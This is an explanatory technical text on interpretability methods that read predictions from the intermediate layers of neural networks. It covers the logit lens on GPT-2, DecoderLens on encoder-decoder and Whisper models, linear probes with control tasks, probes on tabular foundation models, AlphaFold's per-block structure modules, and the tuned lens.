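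As Belrose and colleagues point out, zero is a somewhat arbitrary replacement for the missing updates. The later blocks may add much the same vector for every input, and the head may depend on that vector. In the cat, dog and horse example, the state before the last block was (0, 2), and the frozen head gave "dog" a probability of 0.844. Suppose the last block adds (2, −0.5) on average over all pictures. Replacing its update with this average gives a state of (2, 1.5), and the head then gives "cat" a probability of 0.592. The readout changes from "dog" to "cat" even though the average is the same for every picture and so contains no information about this one.

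It is reasonable to replace the later blocks' contribution with either zero or its average over inputs. With zero, the readout shows what the head would predict if those blocks did nothing, and with the average, what it would predict if they added the same average contribution for every input. So when a middle layer seems to favour certain predictions for all inputs, the cause may be that the average was left out.

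It is also possible to keep some of the later blocks. In a 2021 extension of the logit lens, nostalgebraist kept the last block and fed it the intermediate state directly:

head(norm(h_l + F_(L−1)(h_l)))

This variant was meant to improve the readouts of GPT-Neo, on which the plain version fails, but it only partly succeeded. It assumes that the last block, which normally receives h_(L−1), can also process a much earlier state.

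### Two placements of normalization

The argument above assumes a clear skip path, as in transformers that normalize inside each block. Each of their layers has two updates:

h′ = h + attention(norm(h))
h_next = h′ + feedforward(norm(h′))

If both updates are zero, h_next equals h, and only the final normalization and the head remain.

In the original transformer design, the normalization comes after each addition:

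h′ = norm(h + attention(h))
h_next = norm(h′ + feedforward(h′))

Here, setting the updates to zero still leaves two normalizations per layer, so a readout needs a rule for handling them. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out a rule for the network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program. The network is a 15-layer encoder that keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Before each addition, it multiplies the state by 30^(1/4), or about 2.34, to stabilize training.

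To read layer k, Sandmann and colleagues run the remaining layers with the outputs of all attention and feed-forward steps set to zero. They keep the normalizations and their learned gains but remove the learned biases, and they recompute each mean and standard deviation from the altered state. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the constant 2.34. After the fifth layer, ten layers remain, so the state passes through 20 of these bias-free normalizations before it reaches the head. After the last layer, no layers remain, and the readout passes the check against the model's own answer.

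The readout has to keep the gains because their effects multiply. If one of the 768 numbers has a gain of 1.1 at every step and another has a gain of 1, then 20 steps stretch the first by a factor of 6.7 relative to the second, if we ignore the subtraction of the mean. The full network applies this stretching to an early layer's output, so a readout without it would give the head a vector with the wrong proportions.

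The biases are removed for consistency, since each is a fixed vector that a later layer adds to the state, and all other contributions from later layers are set to zero. Keeping the biases makes little difference in Leela, changing the share of chess puzzles that a layer solves by at most 2.7 percentage points. Sandmann and colleagues note that biases might also help convert one layer's basis into another's, in which case removing them would make a readout worse. They leave open how much of each role the biases play.

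### The logit lens on GPT-2

GPT-2 normalizes inside its blocks, so the simple form of the procedure applies to it. In 2020, the post *interpreting GPT* used that form on the largest version, which has 48 blocks, numbered 0 to 47. The test text was part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. For each position in the text, its plots show the top token at each layer, the rank of the model's final top token at that layer, and the KL divergence between that layer's distribution and the final one.

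The distributions gradually converged on the final one, often coming close to it well before the last block. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, such as a word of the right grammatical type, and then better ones. An early guess for the token after "model with 175" was "million", and the final prediction was a comma. The actual next word in the abstract is "billion". The final top token usually ranked high by the middle layers, even where it was not yet first.

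Convergence was sometimes abrupt. In another test, the text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma" but stopped before the last word, which the model had to predict. It correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low in the readouts until the very last layers.

The post also reported that the input seemed to disappear from the readout after the first block. GPT-2's head is the transpose of the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, so applying the head before the first block returns roughly the input token, with near certainty. After one block, the readout looked more like the final output, 47 blocks later, than like the input. This surprised nostalgebraist, who had expected the early layers to resemble the input and gradually shift toward the output.

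A reader, Gurkenglas, then pointed out that the plots showed only KL(final‖layer), and that a large drop in it does not imply a long jump because KL divergence is not a distance. In an addendum, nostalgebraist accepted that the picture of a jump followed by a smooth path had been misleading, and plotted KL(input‖layer) as well. This rose quickly after the first block, but changed far less than KL(final‖layer) did. KL(final‖layer) was well above 30 at the input, while KL(input‖layer) never reached 30.

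The formula for KL divergence explains most of this difference. The readout of the raw input gives almost all its probability to one token. If it gives a probability of e^(−40) to the token that has nearly all the probability in the final output, KL(final‖input) is about 40. In the other direction, KL(input‖layer) is roughly −ln p, where p is the probability that the layer gives to the input token. Even a layer that spreads its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens scores only 10.8. The original plots exaggerated the break because they compared everything with such a concentrated distribution.

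The addendum also showed that the input does not disappear completely. Later layers often ranked the input token in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high for a vocabulary of that size, and they preserved the first "plasma" strikingly well. The post's tentative explanation is that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later ones can copy them. However, "G" and "PT" were not similarly preserved when "GPT" first appeared, which counts against this idea.

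### A linear classifier on one summary vector

In most vision transformer image classifiers, the head reads only the CLS vector, so the procedure applies unchanged. In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) also applied the head to the vectors of individual image patches, which the head never receives in normal use. They tested seven models on five images per class from ImageNet-S, a set of labelled photographs.

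The score for a readout is 1 − r/C, where C is the number of classes and r is the number of classes ranked above the correct one. With 1,000 classes, a readout that ranks the correct class third scores 0.998. The average score rose with depth in all seven models, for both CLS and patch vectors. After the last block, the correct class ranked first for 52% to 90% of the patch vectors, depending on the model.

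In the models that classify from CLS, these final patch vectors have no effect on the answer, because no later block passes their content to CLS. The high percentages therefore show only that the class can be read from them. The patches also acquire class information from one another. When Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between patches in ViT-B/32, the share of patch vectors that ranked the correct class first fell from 60.73% to 0.12%. Blocking attention from the patches to CLS left the share unchanged.

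One of the seven models classifies from the average of all patch vectors instead of a CLS vector. With a linear head, its final scores are the average of the scores for each patch, so each patch's readout is its contribution to the final scores (again leaving normalization aside). This model had the lowest percentage of correct patches, 52.09%, even though its final patch vectors determine the answer, which is possible because the average can be right when individual patches are wrong.

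Vilas and colleagues also fitted linear probes to ViT-B/32. The probes classified more accurately than the frozen head in some inner layers, but their scores did not predict which patches mattered to the network's decision. Importance scores based on the frozen head did, since accuracy changed as expected when the researchers removed patches in order of those scores. The comparison was not entirely equal, because the frozen-head scores came from gradients with respect to the attention weights, while the probe scores measured only how well each patch revealed the class.

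### A head that reads every position

Leela's head for choosing moves needs the vectors of all 64 squares. A small network first processes each square's vector separately. Two linear maps then turn the result into a "source" vector, for a piece leaving the square, and a "target" vector, for a piece arriving there. The score for a move from square i to square j is the dot product

score(i, j) = source_i · target_j

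This gives a 64 × 64 table of scores. The head adjusts the scores for pawn promotions, discards illegal moves and applies softmax to the rest. To read an earlier layer, Sandmann and colleagues apply the remaining normalizations to all 64 vectors from that layer, then give them to the head.

This readout uses more of the network's state than a logit lens on a language model. At the last position of a text, the logit lens reads one vector, so it misses anything stored at earlier positions that attention would bring over later. Leela's head reads every vector in the layer, so it doesn't miss information because of its position, though it can still miss information in a form it cannot use.

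Because illegal moves are filtered out, any state, even random noise, produces a legal move, so a legal move from an early layer is not evidence of chess understanding at that layer. The quality of the moves is better evidence, and it improves with depth. Even the readout before the first layer gives interpretable preferences, possibly because Leela's input already encodes which squares a piece could reach from each square.

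### A head that looks up labelled examples

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes the model's head as a soft nearest-neighbour search over the labelled rows of the table. The head has no fixed weights for each class. Before the search, the model compresses each row into a single vector and passes all the vectors through 24 layers, where the unlabelled rows can use information from the labelled ones.

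The head multiplies the vector of an unlabelled row by a learned matrix to get a query q, and the vector of each labelled row n by another to get a key k_n. It then computes

a_n = softmax over n of (q · k_n / √d)
probability of class c = sum of a_n over all rows n with label c

Here d is the length of q and k_n, and dividing by √d keeps the dot products from growing with d. TabPFN-3 does this six times in parallel, with d = 64 and different matrices each time, and averages the results. It also rescales the queries according to the size of the table.

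Suppose there are three labelled rows, and q · k_n / √d takes the following values at an early layer and at the last one:

| Row | Label | Early similarity | Early weight | Final similarity | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0.422 | 2 | 0.576 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 0.155 | 1 | 0.212 |
| 3 | B | 1 | 0.422 | 1 | 0.212 |

Adding up the weights for each label, class A gets 0.578 at the early layer and 0.788 at the last.

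Gong and colleagues could apply this head at every depth because the vectors have 512 numbers at each of the 24 layers and the head's matrices do not depend on the layer. They point out that the boundary between classes can still move, because the vectors of the labelled rows change with depth, as do those of the unlabelled rows. A linear classifier, by contrast, compares the vectors at every layer with the same fixed weights.

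Comparing vectors from the same layer with one another makes the head more tolerant of some changes between layers. If the head compared raw vectors by dot product, rotating all of a layer's vectors together would not change its output, because rotation preserves dot products. The actual head uses learned matrices that give more weight to some directions than to others, so its output still depends on the basis.

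It is also easier to get a correct answer from an early layer here than in an image classifier. The head receives the true labels of the labelled rows directly, whichever layer it is applied to, so answering well requires only that rows of the same class have similar vectors. Two earlier stages have also already analysed the columns and combined them into row vectors before the first of the 24 layers.

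### A whole decoder as the head

For encoder-decoder models, the DecoderLens method of Langedijk and colleagues uses the entire decoder as the head. In the same notation as before:

normal output = decoder(norm(encoder_n(input)))
readout at layer i = decoder(norm(encoder_i(input)))

Here n is the number of encoder layers. Only the encoder is cut short, and every decoder layer runs as usual, so the readout is a complete output.

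Langedijk and colleagues first asked Flan-T5, a language model that follows instructions, for the capitals of the 193 UN member states. They tested three sizes of the model, each with 24 encoder layers. With normally capitalized prompts, an intermediate layer gave more correct answers than the last layer in all three models. With lower-case prompts, the last layer was always best. This may be because the model splits 188 of the 193 lower-case country names into several tokens, but only 87 of the capitalized ones, and it may need more layers to combine the tokens.

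A correct answer could also disappear and return. For Colombia, one model's output was Bogotá at layer 12, "Buenos Aires" at layer 19 and Bogotá again at layer 24. The decoder may have misread the states in between, so this sequence doesn't necessarily mean that the encoder changed its answer twice.

The second task allowed a more controlled test. Langedijk and colleagues trained small models with six encoder layers to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The models solved 93% of new formulas. Only 242 outputs have the correct format, and on average 29% of them satisfy a given formula, so chance is 29%. Readouts from the input embedding and the first two layers scored below chance, while those from layers 3 and 4 scored well above it.

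The layer 3 readout could already solve formulas that join variables with "and", since each variable's value can be read off separately. It failed when two variables depended on each other. For a formula that requires exactly one of "not d" and "not a" to be true, it made both a and d false, as if each "not" stood alone. From layer 4 on, the readout correctly made a false and d true. In formulas made of two such parts, layer 3 gave this kind of local solution for at least one part in 87% of cases and for both in 53%. Because the errors follow a consistent rule related to the input, they are good evidence about what the encoder represents at that layer.

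Translation showed a similar progression. The test used NLLB-600M, which has 12 encoder layers, and 1,012 sentences in each language pair. Quality rose sharply about halfway through the encoder, except for translations into Xhosa and Zulu, for which the model had less training data. Langedijk and colleagues suggest that the poor results from the middle layers for these two languages may partly reflect the decoder handling unfamiliar states poorly. In one example, a sentence about a shopping television channel, layer 4 produced a French translation in which the channel itself was for sale, and layer 5 corrected this.

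### Speech recognition

Langedijk and colleagues also tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on 100 recordings in each of nine languages. The medium version has 24 encoder layers. For a recording of "turning off gadgets that are not in use can save a lot of energy", the readouts were:

| Encoder layers | Output |
|---|---|
| 1–7 | nothing |
| 8–14 | fluent or repetitive text unrelated to the recording |
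| 15–19 | correct except for "news" in place of "in use" |
| 20 | correct except for "used" in place of "in use" |
| 21–24 | correct |

Most recordings followed this general pattern. Usable output appeared at later layers for translating the speech into English than for transcribing it.

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, applied the same method to the larger whisper-large-v3, which has 32 encoder layers, using 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese. They found that without the final normalization, the decoder struggled to write coherent text. Up to layer 22, the output was mostly empty or only punctuation. Between layers 20 and 27, the decoder sometimes began correctly and then invented the rest. For a recording that starts "Yes, I need repose", layer 26 gave "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." From layer 27, the decoder began to repeat text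 in loops, which affected around 60% of the recordings and were worst at layer 30. Only the last two layers gave fluent, correct transcripts.

A smaller head is less able to generate spurious material of this kind. *Behind the Scenes* (2025) read emotion labels, not text, from the layers of a Whisper encoder. With the original encoder, the KL divergence from the final prediction was lowest near layer 27 and then rose. After fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains small matrices added to the model, agreement with the final label rose sharply from about layer 27 and became almost perfect at the top. The original encoder was trained to transcribe speech, so its top layers may be specialized for that task at the expense of emotion.

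Qwen2-Audio, a second model that Glazer and colleagues tested, gives the clearest sign of the decoder's influence. By their description, it uses the same whisper-large-v3 encoder, with its weights frozen, but passes the encoder's output to a language model with about 7 billion parameters. With this decoder, the last five encoder layers gave reliable transcripts. These include layers 28 to 30, which produced many repetition loops with Whisper's decoder, so the loops cannot mean that the encoder had not yet extracted the words.

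When Glazer and colleagues gave Qwen2-Audio's decoder states from earlier layers, the phrase "Kids are talking by the door" appeared at least once in the output for 390 of the 400 recordings, whatever their language. The decoder probably memorized the phrase from a set of emotional speech recordings in the training data, so a readout that repeats it gives almost no information about the recording being decoded.

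## Fitting a separate probe at each layer

A frozen head or decoder was trained only on final states, so its mistakes on an earlier layer may come solely from the difference between that layer's states and final ones. Fitting a new classifier to each layer avoids this problem, but the classifier can learn the task itself, and its score then partly reflects its own ability.

### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio fit the linear probe softmax(W h_k + b) by choosing W and b to minimize the cross-entropy. This is the average of −ln p over the training examples, where p is the probability the probe gives the correct class. Training normally sends gradients back through every layer that contributed to an output, which would change the network to suit the probe, so they block the gradient where the probe reads h_k.

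If the network is already trained, it is simpler to run it once over the whole dataset, save the hidden states and fit the probes to the saved copies. With ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual image network, Alain and Bengio could run about 100 pictures per second through the network but read 6,000 per second from disk.

Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so any local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. A difference between two layers therefore can't come from the optimizer getting stuck in a poor local minimum at one of them. Probes with hidden layers lack this guarantee, so Alain and Bengio considered it too early to use them.

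Image networks often have too many numbers per layer for a probe to handle. In the third stage of ResNet-50, the state has 14 × 14 positions with 1,024 channels each, or 200,704 numbers, so a probe for 1,000 classes would need about 200 million weights. Alain and Bengio suggest three ways to reduce this:

- Keep a random subset of the numbers, always the same one. They kept 1,000 per layer for Inception v3, another image network. This favours small layers, since some had 4,000 numbers to begin with and one had 426,320.
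- Learn a projection to fewer dimensions, although the projection matrix can take up more storage than the probe.
- Pool each channel over all positions, which leaves one number per channel. They did this for ResNet-50.

### Error by layer in ResNet-50

Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The probe at the input got 99% of the validation pictures wrong. The error then fell over the network's 16 blocks:

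| Stage | Channels | Error after first block | Error after last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 512 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 2,048 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The only increase was from 0.76 to 0.77, at the start of the third stage. This regularity is surprising because training optimizes linear separability only at the last layer.

Pooling probably exaggerates the total improvement. At the input, pooling leaves only three numbers, one per colour, and no classifier could recognize many objects from those. The later stages also have more channels, so their probes receive more numbers. Within a stage, however, the number of channels stays the same and the error still fell at every block, so this part of the improvement must come from the content of the states.

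Probes can also reveal layers that contribute nothing. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately bad 128-layer network for recognizing handwritten digits, with one long skip connection around the first half. The network trained successfully, but probes found no useful signal in the bypassed half. This problem could not be detected from the final loss.

### Less information but lower error

The ResNet-50 results seem to conflict with the theorem that processing never adds information, called the data processing inequality. For three variables X, Y and Z, where Z depends on X only through Y,

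I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Let X be the correct class, Y the state at one layer and Z the state at the next. The later state can't contain more information about the class than the earlier one, yet probes on later states predict the class better.

Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal printout of the image file to illustrate the difference between how much information there is and how easy it is to use. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to escape.

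A very small network shows the same effect. It receives two numbers, x and y, each 0 or 1, and its task is to classify them as equal or unequal. Its one hidden layer computes max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x).

| Input | Hidden state | Class |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | same |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | different |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | different |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | same |

A linear probe on the input gets at most three of the four cases right, because no straight line separates the classes. A linear probe on the hidden state gets all four right by checking whether the two numbers add up to more than 0.5. If the four inputs are equally likely, the input carries 2 bits of information, while the hidden state carries only 1.5 because (0, 0) and (1, 1) have become identical. Both contain the full 1 bit about the class, but only the hidden state has it in a form that a linear probe can use.

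### Untrained networks as a baseline

Even random layers can make a probe more accurate. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a small, untrained convolutional network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The test error fell from 8% to 2% over the depth of the network, with the biggest improvement at the first ReLU. A linear classifier can separate the digits more easily using random nonlinear combinations of the pixels than using the pixels themselves. An error of 2% at a late layer is therefore not evidence that the network learned anything during training.

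For this reason, many later studies fit the same probe to a copy of the network with random weights. Belinkov's review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), points out that an accuracy of 87.8% can't be called high or low without something to compare it with. Random weights provide one lower reference point, and always guessing the most common class provides another. For an upper reference point, researchers have used human performance, the best published result, or a model trained directly on the task without frozen states.

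### Control tasks

Probing a random network shows how much of the score comes from the architecture, but measuring the probe's contribution requires a different test. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that labels "walk" as a verb because it has memorized that pairing. Such a probe would score well on any states that let it identify the word, even if they contained no information about grammar.

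Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily a probe can memorize in this way. They started from English text in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags, and built a control task from it:

1. Draw a random tag for each distinct word, using the tag frequencies of the real data.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever its role in the sentence.
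3. Fit the same kind of probe to the same hidden states, with the random tags as the correct answers.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and recalling its tag. Hewitt and Liang took their hidden states from the first layer of ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers. The results, in percent, were:

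| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, fewer than 50 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, so accuracy alone doesn't favor any of them. But the second probe's wide hidden layer let it memorize random tags for most words. Narrowing that layer made the probe much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Stronger weight decay and fewer training sentences could also help. Dropout, which switches off random units during fitting and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help. A probe with low selectivity could have memorized the real tags, but low selectivity doesn't prove that it did.

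The test also changed the ranking of ELMo's layers. These results are for the linear probe:

| Hidden states | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on layer 1 are more accurate than probes on layer 2, which barely beat probes on an untrained network, but probes on layer 2 have the highest selectivity of the three. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 benefit from word identity, which is easier to extract close to the input. In any comparison of layers, then, a probe's accuracy may fall with depth merely because the input word becomes harder to recognize.

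### How powerful a probe should be

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task doesn't resemble language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorization. They propose to measure

I(z; h) − I(z; c(h))

where z is the property, h is the hidden state and c is a control function that alters the state, for example by keeping only the identity of the word. The difference is the information about z that c removes. According to Belinkov, later work by Zhu and Rudzicz showed that the two criteria are almost equivalent in theory and in practice, so the choice between them may matter little.

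Pimentel and colleagues also favour the most powerful probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information a state contains. That makes sense for a single representation but not for comparing layers, since by the data processing inequality the total information can't rise with depth.

A more complex probe can still be useful. Hewitt and Liang's second task was to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. After they tuned the probes for selectivity, the simplest one reached 91.0% accuracy and one with two hidden layers reached 92.8%. The simplest probe therefore seems unable to extract some of the information about sentence structure.

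Another approach is to charge a probe for its complexity. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, ask how many bits it would take to send the correct labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In one version of the calculation, the cost is

total length = bits to describe the probe + Σ −log₂ p(correct label)

Suppose there are 1,000 labels. Encoding them takes 152 bits with a simple probe that gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, and 14.5 bits with a powerful probe that gives each 0.99. If describing the simple probe takes 200 bits and describing the powerful one takes 2,000, the simple probe has the shorter total, at 352 bits compared with 2,014.5. A probe that memorizes thousands of pairings takes many bits to describe, so this measure penalizes it, and does not require searching for suitable settings as selectivity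 does.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case in which selectivity was misleading. Its prompt-based method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, but a separate test gave the opposite result. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe explains success on random labels, but states that identify each word clearly also make random word labels easier to learn.

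Control tasks also need something that repeats, as words do. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Pictures present the same problem, because a random label for one picture doesn't help predict the label of another. One solution is to build the control around a shortcut in the data.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits a separate probe at each layer of two decoder-only language models. The probes predict whether a hidden state from a chain of written reasoning will recover the correct answer when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which left position as the only clue. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control,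 by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, takes high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property. Belinkov is more cautious. He thinks absolute claims about a representation's quality are hard to support, but that good controls allow relative claims about how easily a probe can extract a property. Whether the network uses the property is a separate question that requires interventions.

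### Probes on tabular encoders

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared three tabular models. They fitted linear probes to the hidden states of labelled rows and tested them on unlabelled ones, over 49 classification datasets. Always guessing the most common class would score about 0.50 on average. For TabPFNv2, which has 12 blocks numbered 0 to 11, the results were:

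| Readout | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe after block 2 | 0.287 |
| Probe after block 8 | 0.467 |
| Probe after block 9 | 0.780 |
| Probe after block 10 | 0.798 |
| Probe after block 11 | 0.602 |
| Complete model | 0.854 |

TabICLv2 has a very different profile. It compresses each row into one vector, then passes the vectors through 12 in-context blocks, where the rows exchange information. A linear probe on the input to these blocks already reached an accuracy of 0.812. After the first block, a classifier that looks up the five most similar labelled rows reached 0.824, compared with 0.864 for the complete model. The in-context blocks contain about 95% of the parameters but improve the accuracy that can be read from the vectors by only a few points.

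A probe that found nothing useful should score about 0.50, the same as always guessing the most common class, but TabPFNv2's score after block 2 is far lower. A likely reason is that the states of labelled rows contain their own labels, so a probe can learn to read those labels and then has nothing to read in an unlabelled row. The jump at block 9 may therefore partly mark the point where the states of the two kinds of row start to become similar. However, labels in the states don't always make early readouts fail, because TabICLv2's labelled rows carry labels too and readouts work there from the start.

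There is also evidence that the model's own predictions depend on block 9. When Biloš and colleagues forced that block's attention between rows to be uniform, the model's accuracy fell from 0.874 to 0.488.

On the output of block 11, the probe scores 0.602 and the model's own head scores 0.854, so the output clearly contains class information that the probe doesn't use. Biloš and colleagues also fitted a new head with a hidden layer, but it scored only about 1.6 points higher than a linear one on the 42 datasets where both fits finished.

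Comparing an old probe with a refitted one can distinguish lost information from information that has changed form. When Biloš and colleagues disabled the block of TabICLv2 that compresses the rows, the model's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.583. At the input to the in-context blocks, the accuracy of the probe fitted on the intact model fell from 0.812 to 0.555, but a refitted probe reached 0.752. Most of the readable class information had survived in a form that the later blocks could not use properly.

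### Testing a probe on other layers

A probe fitted at one layer can also test whether other layers use the same basis. Balef and colleagues fitted a linear probe (logistic regression) at each layer of six tabular models and applied each probe to all the other layers. To keep labels out of the states, they moved half of the labelled rows into the unlabelled part of the table and fitted the probes on those rows.

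Probes fitted at one layer worked better on later layers than on earlier ones. The same held for tasks with more than two classes and, with a different type of probe, for predicting numbers. Balef and colleagues conclude that each layer adds new features and preserves those from earlier layers.

In a simple case, an early state is (a, 0) and a later one is (a, b), where both a and b indicate the class. A probe fitted to the early state relies on a, which stays in the same position in the later state. A probe fitted to the later state may rely mostly on b, whose position is always zero in the early state.

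The asymmetry could also arise without new features. If later layers only move the classes further apart along an existing direction, any probe that uses this direction will do better on those layers. Both explanations require the layers to share at least part of their basis, because otherwise an early probe would fail on later states.

### A structure module for each block of AlphaFold 2

Some answers, such as the three-dimensional structure of a protein, are too complex for a linear probe. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting these structures, has a trunk of 48 blocks called Evoformers. These process one array of data about related protein sequences and another about pairs of residues, the amino acids that make up a protein. A structure module then takes the pair array and one row of the sequence array. It starts with all residues at the same point and moves and rotates them step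 by step into a folded shape.

To see how the prediction develops, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, froze the main network and trained a separate structure module for each of its 48 blocks. The network processes each protein four times, feeding its output back in after each pass, which gives 4 × 48 = 192 intermediate structures. Balef and colleagues similarly retrained a decoder for every layer of their tabular models.

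After the first few blocks, the intermediate structures improved smoothly. Both domains of the protein LmrP reached the correct structure early in the network. The structure of Orf8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, changed several times and needed nearly the full depth.

A structure module is much more powerful than a linear probe, and it may compute parts of the fold that the trunk has not yet determined. An accurate structure at block 5 therefore shows what that block's state and a trained module can achieve together. Differences between blocks depend less on the module's power because all 48 modules are the same type, although some may have trained better than others. The contrast between LmrP and Orf8 avoids this problem because the same 48 modules produced both sets of structures.

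## Learning a translation from each layer to the head

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues keeps the head frozen and learns only a small correction for each layer, which converts that layer's states into the form the head was trained on. This is a compromise between using the frozen head directly and training a separate readout for each layer.

### Failures of the frozen head

Belrose and colleagues started from language models on which the logit lens works badly. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the readouts made no sense before layer 21, even with the model's last block kept in place. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, two other open models, the top token was often the input token.

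A readout can also favour certain tokens regardless of the text. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the readout's probability for each token over a large body of text, did the same for the final output, and computed the KL divergence of the readout's average from the final one. The bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For comparison, the divergence between the averaged final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, was 0.0068 bits.

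Each bit is a factor of two, so a readout with a bias of 4 to 5 bits typically underestimates a token's probability by a factor of 16 to 32. For the two Pythia models, the typical factor is about 1.005.

Such a large bias undermines one popular interpretation of a prediction trajectory as the model revising its beliefs in response to evidence. Nobody can predict the direction of a rational revision from the current belief, because a predictable change should already have happened. With GPT-Neo, anyone who knows which tokens the early readouts underrate can predict that their probability will rise. Belrose and colleagues note that betting against the readout on those tokens would make unlimited profit in expectation.

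Low bias, however, is weak evidence that a readout is good, because a readout that ignores the text and always gives each token its average probability has no bias.

### Missing averages, outliers and drift

These failures happen partly because the frozen head leaves out the average contribution of the later blocks. In the cat, dog and horse example, adding that average back changed the answer from "dog" to "cat".

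Another is that a few numbers in the hidden state can vary far more than the rest, and these outlier dimensions are spread unevenly over the layers. Because the final normalization rescales the whole state, they affect every other number too. Suppose a state has 1,024 numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and one of them grows to 100. The standard deviation rises to about 3.3, so after normalization all the other numbers reach the head at less than a third of their usual size.

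The third reason is representation drift, the gradual change in how layers write the same information. Belrose and colleagues measured it with covariance matrices. A layer's covariance matrix records, for every pair of numbers in the hidden state, how the two vary together across inputs. The similarity of two such matrices C and D is

similarity = ⟨C, D⟩ / (‖C‖ ‖D‖)

where ⟨C, D⟩ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖C‖ is the square root of ⟨C, C⟩. Suppose a layer's states have two uncorrelated numbers with variances 4 and 1. If the next layer doubles both variances, the similarity is 1, because the division cancels any change of scale. If it rotates the states by 90 degrees, the variances swap places and the similarity falls to 8/17, or 0.47.

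In Pythia 12B, two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. Without them, similarity falls smoothly as layers get further apart. The covariance also often changes sharply at the final layer, which fits the large last turn that Liu and colleagues measured in Pythia models. A head trained on final-layer states may therefore decode even the states from the layers just before it incorrectly.

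Covariance is only an indirect measure of drift. If states vary equally in all directions, a rotation leaves their covariance unchanged, even though the head would misread them. New information can also change the covariance while the basis stays the same.

Despite drift, the layers' updates mostly point toward lower loss. Belrose and colleagues found this on Pythia 6.9B when they repeated the gradient test of Jastrzębski and colleagues. At every layer, at least 95% of updates pointed at least partly in the direction that lowers the loss. The cosines never exceeded 0.05 in absolute value, but almost all were far larger than random vectors of the same dimension would give.

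### An offset, then a matrix

The simplest correction adds a learned vector b_l to the state before the frozen normalization and head:

readout_l = softmax(head(norm(h_l + b_l)))

This offset stands in for the missing average. It is the same for every input, so it cannot correct for drift. Belrose and colleagues therefore add a learned square matrix A_l:

tuned lens_l = softmax(head(norm(A_l h_l + b_l)))

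The matrix and the offset together form the translator for layer l. The matrix can shrink an outlier dimension or undo a rotation, such as the 90-degree one in the A and B example. Training starts with A_l as the identity and b_l as zero, which makes the formula equivalent to the ordinary frozen-head readout. A linear map plus an offset is called an affine map, and the documentation for the software package *Tuned Lens* describes the method as replacing the last m layers of a model with an affine map.

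A translator is also much smaller than a new head. For the largest GPT-2, the matrix A_l has 2.6 million entries, while a new head would have 80.4 million. Over 48 layers, translators would need about 123 million parameters and new heads 3.9 billion. The gap is larger for models with larger vocabularies, such as BLOOM, which has over 250,000 tokens. Belrose and colleagues found that new heads also needed considerably more training steps and larger batches, and often ended up with worse perplexity.

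### The model's own output as the target

Belrose and colleagues train each translator to minimize

average over texts of KL(final output ‖ tuned lens_l)

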